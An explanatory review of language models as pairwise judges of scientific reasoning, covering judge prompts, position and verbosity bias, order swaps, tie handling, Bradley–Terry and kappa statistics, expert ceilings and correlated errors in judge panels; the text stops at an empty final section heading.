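# Language models as pairwise judges of scientific reasoning: rubrics, position bias and agreement with experts

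## How a language model compares two scientific answers

A pairwise judge is a language model that receives a question and two answers and states which answer is better. Researchers use these verdicts to rank competing models, select research ideas, and train other models on questions that have no answer key. They use a model because scientists' time is scarce and expensive. Whether this works depends on how often the model's verdict matches the one a scientist would give, which varies with the details of the set-up.

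Suppose the question is whether a satellite in a low circular orbit speeds up or slows down as it slowly loses energy to drag in the thin upper atmosphere.

The first answer has four paragraphs with headings. It defines drag, gives the drag equation, notes that the force always points against the motion, and concludes that the satellite slows down and then sinks because it is too slow to stay up. The second answer is three sentences long. It gives the total energy of a circular orbit of radius r as −GMm/2r and the kinetic energy as +GMm/2r. Drag lowers the total energy, so r shrinks, the kinetic energy grows and the satellite speeds up.

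The short answer is right. For every joule lost to drag, the satellite loses two joules of gravitational energy and gains one joule of kinetic energy. The long answer goes wrong in one inference, which treats drag as the only force acting along the path. On an inward spiral, gravity also has a forward component along the path, twice as large as the drag. Most of the rest of the long answer is true, and it is better written than the short one.

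### From the question to a verdict

The judge receives its instructions, the question and both answers as one block of text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published a judge prompt whose parts recur in later studies. It opens with instructions to compare the two answers, explain the comparison briefly and then give a verdict. The criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The prompt also includes an instruction not to favour an answer for its position, its length or the name of the assistant. The question and the two answers follow, one answer in slot A and the other in slot B, with markers showing where each text starts and ends.

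Researchers call the written criteria a rubric. Rubrics range from a single line like this one to a list of points written for one question. The choice matters because, of the six criteria above, accuracy clearly favours the short satellite answer, while depth and level of detail could easily favour the long one. For mathematics and reasoning questions, Zheng and colleagues cut the list to correctness and helpfulness.

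A judge prompt can also include a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues took ten mathematics questions, had GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time) judge a pair of answers to each in both orders, and counted how often it accepted an incorrect answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 judgments with the default prompt, and in 6 when told to solve the problem itself before comparing. The count fell to 3 when they had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call and pasted that solution into the judge prompt as a reference.

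Twenty judgments are few, but the transcripts clearly show how an error in an answer can mislead the judge. In one example, GPT-4 had to find the total price of some books. When it answered the question on its own, it gave the correct total of $280. As a judge, it wrote down the three correct subtotals but added them up to $295, the total in one of the answers it was comparing. Current models would add those subtotals correctly. However, a judge could still repeat the error in the long satellite answer if the physics were near the limit of its ability.

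*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the judge as an ordinary text generator that produces its evaluation piece by piece from the material being evaluated and the surrounding prompt. The judge's written reasoning can therefore influence its verdict only if the reasoning comes first. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, includes a "vanilla" judge that gives only its preference and another that writes its own answer to the question, analyses both candidates, and then decides.

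The judge gives its verdict in a fixed format. Gu and colleagues describe three common ones: a choice between A and B, the same choice with a tie as a third option, and a version with two kinds of tie, "both good" and "both bad". Without a tie option, the judge has to favour one answer. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, used a five-level scale, from A much better through a tie to B much better. The pairwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) permits a tie only when the answers are truly indistinguishable, and also requires the judge to rate its confidence.

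A program then has to find the verdict in the text. Zheng and colleagues required a letter in double square brackets, which a simple search can pick out. Weak judges can fail to follow this format. Vicuna-13B, a small open model they tried without extra training, produced unreadable verdicts in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases depending on the prompt, often because it said which answer was better in an ordinary sentence and left out the bracketed letter. Researchers commonly discard unreadable verdicts, so any reported result should include the share discarded.

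### The second call, and the count

Suppose the long satellite answer was in slot A and the judge rated A somewhat better. That verdict is not yet safe to use, because judges can show position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first (or second) regardless of quality. The size of this bias varies a great deal between judges. It can arise because reversing the answers changes the text the model receives. The standard precaution is an order swap, in which the judge is called a second time with the answers exchanged.

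The judge might instead reverse its preference in the second call and rate the short answer, now in slot A, as much better. Zheng and colleagues would then record a tie, because under their rule an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders. Zhong and colleagues would convert each verdict into a share of a win and average the two. The long answer gets 0.75 from the first call and 0 from the second, so it ends with 0.375, a modest loss. They would also mark the pair as inconsistent, because the judge preferred a different answer in each call.

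Averaging keeps some information about how strong a preference is, which the stricter rule discards. Neither rule shows why a verdict flipped, because a judge with a strong position bias and a judge facing two answers of nearly equal merit can produce the same record. Repeating the calls helps to separate noise from bias. Han, Cho and Bak (2026) ran three evaluations in each order in *MindTailor*, a study of emotional-support messages. When there are very many pairs, assigning the positions at random requires fewer calls and lets the bias average out.

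The usual way to turn verdicts on single pairs into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor a strength score β and sets the probability that i beats j to 1/(1 + e^−(βi − βj)). This probability is 50% when the two scores are equal and about 73% when i's score is one unit higher. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most likely. *MedArena* (2026), in which clinicians compare models' answers, reports these scores alongside Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Elo updates after every match, so its results depend on the order of the matches, whereas Bradley–Terry fits all of them at once.

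The basic formula doesn't allow for ties, so researchers must also decide how to handle them at this stage. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) duplicated all their votes, then counted half of the tied votes as wins for the first model and half as wins for the second. Zhong and colleagues used an extended version of the formula with a separate parameter for ties.

### Pairs or single scores

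In pointwise scoring, the alternative to pairwise comparison, the judge marks one answer at a time, so position bias between answers cannot arise. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) chose it for that reason in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, when they evaluated an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Pointwise scoring also requires far fewer calls to the judge. If 15 models answer one question, scoring their answers takes 15 calls, while comparing every pair takes 105, or 210 if each pair is judged in both orders. Sorting the answers with fewer comparisons is risky, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out, because a judge's preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

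Researchers use pairwise comparison, despite its drawbacks, mainly where no answer key exists. Zhong and colleagues gave models the facts known before an investigation concluded and asked for hypotheses worth testing. Several hypotheses can be reasonable at that point, so matching each one against the published hypothesis would penalise good alternatives. Marks out of five did not separate the models well either, since 95% to 98% of the marks in the scientific fields were 4 or higher. A judge rarely gives a low mark when it has nothing to compare an answer with, and a second answer provides that comparison.

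Zhong and colleagues also stress that pairwise ratings spread the models over 345 to 490 points per field, while marks spread them over less than one point. This comparison is weak evidence, because the two scales have different units and the width of a rating scale is partly a matter of convention. The crowding at the top of the mark scale is better evidence. The two methods also ordered the models differently, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order) between 0.52 and 0.82. The choice of method therefore affects the ranking, but these correlations do not show which ranking is better.

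Irrelevant features can sway pairwise judgments, which bears directly on the satellite example. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) altered answers by adding features that a judge tends to like but that are unrelated to quality. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, while absolute scores changed in only 9%. When two answers are side by side, a difference in polish may be easier to notice than a missing force. However, the 2025 paper on judgment distributions cites evidence that pointwise scoring is more vulnerable to text written to fool the judge.

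A pairwise verdict also doesn't show how good either answer is on its own. In one of the logic puzzles that Zheng and colleagues print, both answers were wrong, but GPT-4 called both accurate and picked the one it judged clearer. Grading therefore tends to be pointwise. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge marks one student's solution against a reference answer and has to identify missing steps and award partial credit.

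Researchers combine the two methods when they score both answers and pick the one with the higher score. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) tests this on scientific question answering by comparing the judge's picks with those of people who didn't know which system wrote each answer. When the judge's two scores were within two points of each other, its pick matched the human choice in 11 of 22 cases, which is no better than chance. It matched in 9 of 10 cases when the gap was between two and four points, and in all 29 when the gap was above four. The samples are small, but the pattern is a good reason to treat close scores as ties.

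### What counts as scientific reasoning

The satellite question is easy to judge because a derivation settles it. Mathematical solutions are similar, since a grader can check each step, and two competent graders should agree.

Answers drawn from the research literature are harder to judge. On the SciArena platform, a researcher enters a question, a search system retrieves 30 passages from papers, and two randomly chosen models each write an answer with citations. The researcher then votes. About a third of the questions ask for an explanation of a concept, and a quarter ask about the state of the art. The faulty inference in such an answer is often a citation that does not support its sentence. Zhao and colleagues describe a model that was asked how researchers collaborated during the pandemic and cited a study of how American emergency-management agencies coordinated. The sentence reads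 well, so only someone who looks at the cited study will notice the problem.

Comparing clinical answers, as in MedArena, also draws on practitioners' judgment of what is useful for a patient. Research proposals are even harder to check against an answer key, because nobody has done the work yet. *Ideation Arena* (2026) has experts compare proposals on five dimensions and includes small pilots in biology and physics with four specialists each. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) uses one judge for a proposal's likely citation impact and another for its originality.

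"Better" can mean anything from correct to preferred by qualified people. For most of that range, the only way to test a judge is to measure its agreement with expert raters, people with research or professional training in the field who judge the same answers.

### The 2023 study behind the standard figure

Zheng and colleagues coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" and published the first systematic study of the practice, though others had already used models as judges. Their MT-bench has 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories that include creative writing, role-play, coding and mathematics. Six models answered the questions. Fifty-eight people, most of them graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and GPT-4 judged the same answers.

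On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 and a human rater gave the same verdict on 66% of pairs with ties included and 85% with ties excluded. Two humans agreed on 63% and 81%, respectively. This disagreement between humans limits how high any judge can score against a single person's votes, which is known as the expert ceiling.

The study named three biases: position bias, verbosity bias (a preference for longer answers) and self-enhancement bias (a preference for the judge's own answers). The evidence for self-enhancement bias was only suggestive. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, but it also favoured some other models, and the researchers drew no conclusion.

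The verbosity test used 23 answers containing a numbered list, each padded with a reworded copy of that list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. One padded answer, on the central dogma of molecular biology, described transcription and translation twice each, and GPT-3.5 called it more detailed and more accurate. The padding added no errors, so this was a less severe test than the satellite pair.

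The 2023 study covered general chat. Science and engineering knowledge was one of its eight categories, and one sample mathematics question is to evaluate a cubic at x = 2. The study treated its graduate students as experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers, a much weaker standard than training in the field of each question. DeShong and colleagues cite the agreement figure and note that it comes from general chat tasks. Others compare results on scientific tasks with it. In the Night Science study, the judge of citation impact agreed with human annotators on 46 of 60 proposal comparisons and the judge of originality on about 72%, and the paper calls these rates consistent with the 2023 findings.

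### Agreement, ties and chance

The figures so far are raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. The 66% and 85% figures differ because of how ties are treated, and ten invented pairs are enough to reproduce the effect.

| Expert and judge | Pairs | Agree, ties counted | Agree, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick the same answer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| They pick opposite answers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
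| Both call a tie | 1 | 1 | dropped |
| Expert picks, judge calls a tie | 2 | 0 | dropped |
| Expert calls a tie, judge picks | 2 | 0 | dropped |
| Agreement | | 5 of 10 (50%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

The judge is the same in both columns, but dropping ties removes the close pairs, where disagreement is most likely. In the 2023 study, Zheng and colleagues also recorded a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its verdict after the order of the answers was swapped, so the 85% agreement figure excludes every pair on which position bias decided the outcome. Dropping ties left 859 of the 1,343 votes used for the 66% figure.

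The effect of dropping ties is clearer in the second data set, which consists of votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website. With ties dropped, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors on 87% of pairs and Claude-v1 on 84%, but those figures cover only 63% of GPT-4's pairs and 48% of Claude-v1's. With ties counted, agreement was 64% for GPT-4 and 53% for Claude-v1.

Raw agreement also includes agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If an expert and a judge agree on 80 of 100 pairs and each chooses A half the time, they would both choose A on 25% of pairs by chance and both choose B on another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each chooses A 90% of the time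 instead, chance agreement rises to 0.82, and the same 80 agreements give a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

Zheng and colleagues give chance agreement as 33% with ties and 50% without. With these values, the formula converts GPT-4's agreement rates of 66% and 85% to roughly 0.49 and 0.70. The correction is crude because it assumes that both raters use every option equally often, but it suggests that the higher chance agreement without ties explains only part of the rise.

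Science studies report both raw agreement and kappa, and the two need careful interpretation. Zhao and colleagues had second experts re-judge 400 SciArena comparisons and found raw agreement of 0.82 and a weighted kappa of 0.76. Weighted kappa penalizes a near miss less than an outright contradiction. *DeepSurvey* (2026) also uses Fleiss' kappa, a version for whole panels. It replaces one human on the panel with the model and measures how the panel's agreement changes.

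In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges label single outputs. On one question, a judge matched the experts' combined label 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. On a five-level score, the judge matched exactly only 66.7% of the time, but the weighted kappa was higher, at 0.84, because the judge was almost never off by more than one level.

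## What the statistics of paired comparison say about order, ties and disagreeing experts

Answer order, ties and disagreement between experts affect a judge's agreement rate. Statisticians worked out much of the mathematics of these effects before language models existed, in areas such as sports and chess.

### Adding order to the Bradley–Terry model

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that the judge chooses A (the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance to B's) equal s, which is A's strength score minus B's. Log-odds of 0 mean A has a 50% chance of being chosen, log-odds of 0.85 mean 70%, and negative log-odds mean B is more likely to be chosen.

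An order term b extends this to position bias. The log-odds of A become s + b when A comes first and s − b when A comes second, so a positive b means the judge favours whichever answer comes first. Davidson and Beaver proposed this kind of model in 1977, and in sports the same term represents home advantage. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models and gives each judge its own b.

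Suppose a judge chooses A in 70% of calls when A comes first and in 50% when A comes second. In log-odds, these rates are 0.85 and 0. If s is the judge's preference for A and b is the effect of coming first, then s + b = 0.85 and s − b = 0, so s and b are both about 0.42. Removing b leaves log-odds of 0.42, which is a 60% preference for A.

If the researchers had run only the calls with A first, they would know only that s + b = 0.85. That fits an unbiased judge that prefers A 70% of the time (s = 0.85, b = 0), a judge that has no preference between A and B but favours the first slot (s = 0, b = 0.85), or even one that prefers B (s = −0.4, b = 1.25). Ten thousand more calls in the same order would measure the sum more precisely but would not separate s from b. Swapping the order reverses the sign of b and leaves s unchanged, which gives two equations for two unknowns.

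Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which shows that judging every pair twice is not strictly necessary. If a judge sees three pairs once each: A before B, B before C, and C before A, the log-odds in favour of the first answer add up to 3b because the strengths cancel. The method fails if some competitors always come first and the others always come second. A laboratory that always puts its new model before the baseline has this problem, and no analysis of the same data can fix it.

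Many researchers average the results from the two orders. In the example, the average of 70% and 50% is 60%, which matches the model. The two methods differ more when the effects are large. If a judge chooses A 98% of the time when A is first and 50% when A is second, the average is 74% but the model gives 87.5%. Cai and colleagues show that averaged probabilities generally do not fit any single set of Bradley–Terry scores. Averaging is still fine for deciding which of two answers the judge prefers, because both methods always pick out the same one.

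A constant b is a simplification. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, notes that the standard models with ties and order effects fit real data poorly, so people rarely use them. His model, tested on US Chess Open results, allows both the order effect and the chance of a draw to grow with the players' strength. Similarly, a judge might show more position bias when comparing two excellent answers than when comparing two poor ones.

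The Bradley–Terry model also places all competitors on a single line. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A should beat C 69% of the time. This satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least as often as the higher of the other two rates. According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the field, the standard models have this property and treat all observations as independent. A judge that weighs correctness in one pairing and depth in another can violate strong stochastic transitivity, and correcting for presentation order will not fix the violation.

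### Ties, half points and forced guesses

Rao and Kupper added ties to the model in 1967 by giving the judge a threshold, t. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Paired comparison model* gives their formulas. The log-odds of choosing A are s − t instead of s, the log-odds of choosing B are −s − t, and the remaining probability goes to ties. With s = 0.42 and t = 0.4, the judge chooses A 51% of the time, chooses B 30% of the time and calls a tie 19% of the time. When t is zero, there are no ties and the model is the same as the original.

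Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970 that keeps the odds of A against B the same whether or not ties are possible. When researchers drop ties, the remaining verdicts still favour A 60% of the time under Davidson's model, but 62% of the time under Rao and Kupper's. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) extends Davidson's model to choices among more than two items. Agresti (1992) describes models for graded scales, which run from a strong preference for one item to a strong preference for the other.

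A tie option does not remove position bias. A judge with no preference between the answers (s = 0), but with b = 0.42 and t = 0.4, chooses the answer shown first 51% of the time and the other answer 30%, a gap of 20 points after rounding. Without ties, the gap would be 21 points.

Researchers who allow ties usually count each one as half a win. A tie-free scale instead makes the judge pick a winner even when it finds no difference. Suppose systems A and B answer the same 100 questions. The judge finds a difference on 60 of them and prefers A's answer on 36. It finds no difference on the other 40. If ties count as half a win, A scores 36 + 20 = 56. If the judge picks at random on those 40 pairs, A's expected score is still 56.

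However, the guesses add noise. A fixed half point has no variance, whereas a coin flip between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.25. With 100 questions, the standard error of A's score rises from 3.8 to 5.0 points. The researchers would need 68% more questions to recover the lost precision.

Forcing a choice can help only if the judge picks the better answer more often than chance in the pairs it would have called ties. When the aim is to compare two systems, even that may not be enough. Suppose A's answer is slightly better in 24 of the 40 close pairs, and the judge's forced choices are right 60% of the time. A's expected score rises only from 56 to 56.8, which is too little to offset the added noise. In this example, the judge would have to be right on about 72% of the close pairs before forced choice made the comparison more sensitive. Lower accuracy is enough when someone has to take one answer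 from every pair, for example to train a model, because any accuracy above 50% then improves the selection.

Forced choice biases the score if position decides the close pairs. If the judge picks slot A on all 40 of them and system A always occupies that slot, A scores 76 instead of 56, and adding more questions would not correct the error. Assigning the slots at random turns this bias into random noise, like that from coin flips. Judging each close pair in both orders gives each answer one win, which averages to half a point. This is the same score as a tie, which forced choice doesn't allow, but it takes two calls to the judge.

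Statisticians studied a similar problem with the sign test, which compares the number of wins with the number of losses. Putter showed in 1955 that breaking ties at random makes the test less powerful. Hemelrijk proved in *A Theorem on the Sign Test When Ties Are Present* (1952) that leaving ties out gives a more powerful test than splitting them equally between the two sides. With 200 questions in the same proportions as above, A has 72 wins, 48 losses and 80 ties. Leaving out the ties gives 72 wins out of 120, with a p-value of about 0.04. Splitting them gives 112 out of 200, with a p-value of about 0.10.

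The split version of the test overstates the noise because it treats the half points as if they were 80 real coin flips. Researchers can still use half points and report 56% as the score, as long as they calculate its uncertainty correctly. Leaving out ties is safer in this test than in an agreement rate, where it raises the figure.

### The expert ceiling

We can estimate the expert ceiling with a simple model. Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability p. Two experts agree if both pick the better answer or both pick the other one, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)².

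Researchers can observe the agreement rate, a, and solve for p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. If two experts agree on 82% of pairs, as Zhao and colleagues found on SciArena, then p = 0.9. A perfect judge always picks the preferable answer, so it would match a single expert's vote 90% of the time.

| Agreement between two experts | Agreement of a perfect judge with one expert |
|---|---|
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 82% |
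| 82% | 90% |
| 90% | 95% |

The same model converts a judge's agreement rate into an accuracy. If a judge picks the preferable answer with probability j and an expert does so with probability p, they agree with probability jp + (1 − j)(1 − p). When p is 0.9, a judge that agrees with experts on 74% of pairs has an accuracy of 80%, and one that agrees on 82% has an accuracy of 90%, the same as an expert.

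This also explains how a judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, two humans agreed on 81% of pairs with ties excluded, and GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85%. Under the statistical model, the ceiling on agreement with a human is 89%, so 85% is possible without any error in the data. The comparison is rough because the 81% and 85% figures cover different sets of pairs.

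The usual formula for the ceiling relies on assumptions that may not hold, including that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that experts always agree on 64% of pairs and are evenly split on the rest. They still agree 82% of the time overall (64% plus half of 36%), but no judge could match a single expert's vote more than 82% of the time. If experts vote independently and there are no ties, an agreement rate of 82% is consistent with any ceiling from 82% to the 90% given by the usual formula, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

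Experts may also make the same mistakes. Two physicists in a hurry might both choose the long satellite answer because it looks thorough. If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, an agreement rate of 82% implies that each expert's accuracy p is about 0.85, rather than the 0.9 implied by independent errors. A judge that always picked the better answer would then match one expert only 85% of the time, while a judge that shared the experts' mistakes could agree with them more often, so high agreement with experts doesn't prove that a judge is accurate.

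Some questions may have no single preferable answer. One clinician may value caution and another brevity, and neither is making an error. In that case p is better read as the share of experts in the majority, and a "perfect" judge is one that predicts the majority.

Ties change the formula as well. If an expert who misses the right verdict is equally likely to give either of the other two, the agreement rate is p² + (1 − p)²/2. In the 2023 study, humans agreed with each other on 63% of pairs with ties included, which gives a ceiling of about 78%. GPT-4 agreed with humans on 66%.

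### Testing whether a judge can replace an expert

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule for deciding whether a judge is good enough, which the ceiling does not provide. Their test needs at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one rater at a time and compares both that rater and the judge with the remaining raters.

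Suppose three experts vote A, A and B on a pair, and the judge says A. When the expert who voted B is left out, the judge matches both remaining votes and that expert matches neither, so only the judge gets credit. When one of the experts who voted A is left out, the judge and that expert each match one of the two remaining votes, so both get credit. The researchers repeat this for every pair and compare the two credit rates.

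Calderon and colleagues allow the judge to be somewhat worse than the person it would replace because it is much cheaper. They set this allowance, ε, at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge beats a rater if its credit rate is significantly higher than the rater's rate minus ε. It passes overall if it beats at least half the raters after a correction for multiple testing.

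For example, an expert might get credit on 85 of 100 pairs and the judge on 75. The 10-point gap is within the allowance of 20, but 100 pairs are slightly too few to rule out a true gap of 20 (p ≈ 0.06). With the same rates on 150 pairs, the judge would count as beating this expert, at least before the correction, so a judge can pass without being as good as an expert.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten data sets. At least one model passed the test on nine of them with some form of prompt, but none passed on the tenth, the MT-bench answer pairs. GPT-4o matched the majority vote on 68% of those pairs but did not significantly beat any of the three experts. That result is weak evidence against the models, because each pair had only about two human votes, so leaving one out usually left a single vote for comparison.

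The test also requires the same raters to judge all the items, which is impractical on a voting website. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They draw three human votes for each item, replace one at random with the judge's verdict, and check whether the panel's chance-corrected agreement falls. They repeat this on many resampled sets of items. The judge passes if the panel's disagreement is very unlikely to have risen by more than 10%.

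Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with the default prompt. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%), although choosing the best of several prompts on the same data makes a pass easier. About 100 items were often enough, but labels with only two options, the kind that pairwise judging without ties produces, needed more.

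One data set had independent correct labels, which allowed a check on the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a human passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The task was labelling images, and the human raters were 94% accurate, so it bears little resemblance to scientific judging.

Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when chance-corrected agreement between humans is below 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Human agreement was below 0.2 in most of their data sets of preferences between generated outputs. Scientific studies also often have too few votes per comparison. Both tests need three, but the 400 SciArena comparisons with a second expert have two each.

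### How many comparisons are enough

Small differences between systems take many comparisons to detect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) estimates that a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level requires approximately n ≈ 2.63/δ² verdicts, where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%. A win rate of 70% requires about 66 verdicts, while 60% requires about 263, four times as many, because δ is half as large. A win rate of 56% requires about 731.

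These figures exclude ties. If 40% of verdicts are ties, detecting a win rate of 56% among the rest requires about 1,220 comparisons in total. Lee examined pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that already had at least 200 verdicts without ties, and 17.6% of them had win rates within 10 percentage points of 50%. A study that finds no significant difference between such models may be too small to detect one, so its result is not evidence that they are equal.

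Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 verdicts. A pilot this size can rule out a hopeless study, but it cannot set the sample size precisely. If A wins 28 of 50 pilot verdicts, the estimate is 56%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 70%. If the true rate were 70%, the study would need 66 verdicts, but the interval also includes 50%, which would mean no difference.

The formula assumes that the verdicts are independent. Ten verdicts on one question, whether from one judge or ten, provide less evidence about the systems than one verdict on each of ten questions.

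### Why a panel of judges adds less than its size suggests

If nine judges are each right 68% of the time and make independent errors, the majority will be right much more often than any one of them. In practice, though, judges tend to make errors on the same items. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. This number approaches 1/ρ as n grows and never exceeds it.

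Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this number above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% predicted for independent judges and 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. In a separate test on pairs of answers, Kohli again found about two effective votes.

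Strong models from different companies still tend to err on the same pairs. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs of answers with known labels. Each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided as much information as 1.41 independent judges. This effective number of judges does not predict a panel's accuracy. Adding weaker open models and the Gemini models produced a panel of 11 with an effective number of 3.83, but its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the original three.

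Shared errors also make differences between systems look more certain than they are. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges each vote on 100 pairs. The z-score is 2.03 if the 1,000 votes are treated as independent, which is significant at the 5% level, but it falls to 1.52, which is not significant, if each pair is treated as one observation. In up to 28% of their comparisons, the difference was significant only when votes were treated as independent. Researchers should therefore combine the votes on each pair before calculating significance.

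Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, used 21 combinations of model and prompt with an average error correlation of 0.36. They were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel outperformed every member. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Hossain and colleagues did not find that pattern in one of their main data sets. Whether a panel beats its best member therefore has to be checked for each task.

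### What the formulas leave open

In the order model, s is the judge's own preference between two answers and may be unrelated to which is correct. A judge that always chooses the longer answer has no position bias and never declares a tie, but it would still choose the wrong satellite answer every time. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate human preferences separately, from human votes, after they remove the order effect.

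The theory also provides no typical value for b, for a judge's accuracy on close pairs or for the correlation between its errors and those of experts. All three can change with the model, the prompt and the field, so researchers have to measure them on the kind of question the judge will handle.

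## Experiments that swap the order of the two answers

Swapping the order of the two answers guards against position bias and is the most direct way to measure it. The question, answers, rubric and model settings stay the same, so if the verdict changes, the cause is either the new order or chance.

### Separating position from chance

Researchers can measure three things in a swap experiment: order consistency (the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders), the direction of any position bias, and how often the verdict changes when they repeat a call in the same order. Many studies leave out the repeated calls, so their results cannot separate reversals caused by position from those caused by random variation between calls.

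Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Suppose a judge prefers answer A in 80% of calls, whichever answer comes first. It has no position bias, but two calls will still disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A researcher who called it once in each order would find an order consistency of 68% and might attribute the other 32% to position bias. Calling the judge twice in the same order would reveal the mistake, because those calls would also disagree 32% of the time.

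*Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of whether judges favour particular model families, derives a limit on how often a judge with no position bias reverses its verdict when the answers are swapped. If the judge picks answer A with probability p in both orders, its verdict reverses on 2p(1 − p) of pairs, which is never more than 50%. A judge that ignores the answers and picks the first slot with probability q reverses on q² + (1 − q)² of pairs, which is never less than 50%. One judge in the study, from the Gemma family, picked the first slot about 88% of the time, which by the second formula would produce reversals on 79% of pairs.

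If the order of the answers has no effect, chance alone should produce incompatible verdicts after a swap on at most 50% of pairs, or two thirds if the judge can declare a tie. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama3-8B gave incompatible verdicts on 76.2% of pairs, too many for chance alone. The rates for Qwen3-4B (44.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (25.3%) are below both limits, so they could reflect chance, position bias or both.

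If reversals are due to chance alone, the judge should pick the first slot twice about as often as it picks the second slot twice. A clear imbalance is therefore evidence of position bias, even with only one call per order.

A judge that shows no overall preference for either position may still be affected by order, because it could favour the first answer on some questions and the second on others. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares model responses containing advertisements, found that 21% to 28% of GPT-5.4's verdicts, on average across its criteria, changed when the answers were swapped, although the order term fitted to the model's overall preferences was indistinguishable from zero. Only repeated calls to the judge could show whether those changes came from chance or from opposing biases.

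### The early studies

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Wang and colleagues drew attention to position bias. They had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model, and found that changing the order could make Vicuna-13B win on 66 of 80 questions. They recommended judging every pair in both orders and combining the results. Yagubyan points out in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) that Wang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so they did not separately measure how much the verdicts vary by chance.

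In *Judging the Judges*, first released in 2024, Shi and colleagues repeated calls to the judge as well as swapping the answers, and concluded that chance did not explain the position bias. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, highlight their finding that the bias was largest when the two answers were close in quality. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), Shi and colleagues also found that the difference in length between the answers mattered little. That paper itself reports that the order of the criteria in a rubric can also affect verdicts.

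The order model in the previous section predicts more reversals on close pairs, because a constant push towards one slot changes the verdict only when the judge's preference is weaker than the push. But chance also has more influence on close pairs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) kept the order fixed and found that verdicts changed most often between runs when the competing systems were nearly equal. A high reversal rate on close pairs is therefore weak evidence of position bias unless researchers also know how often the verdict changes when the order is fixed.

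### Measurements from 2026

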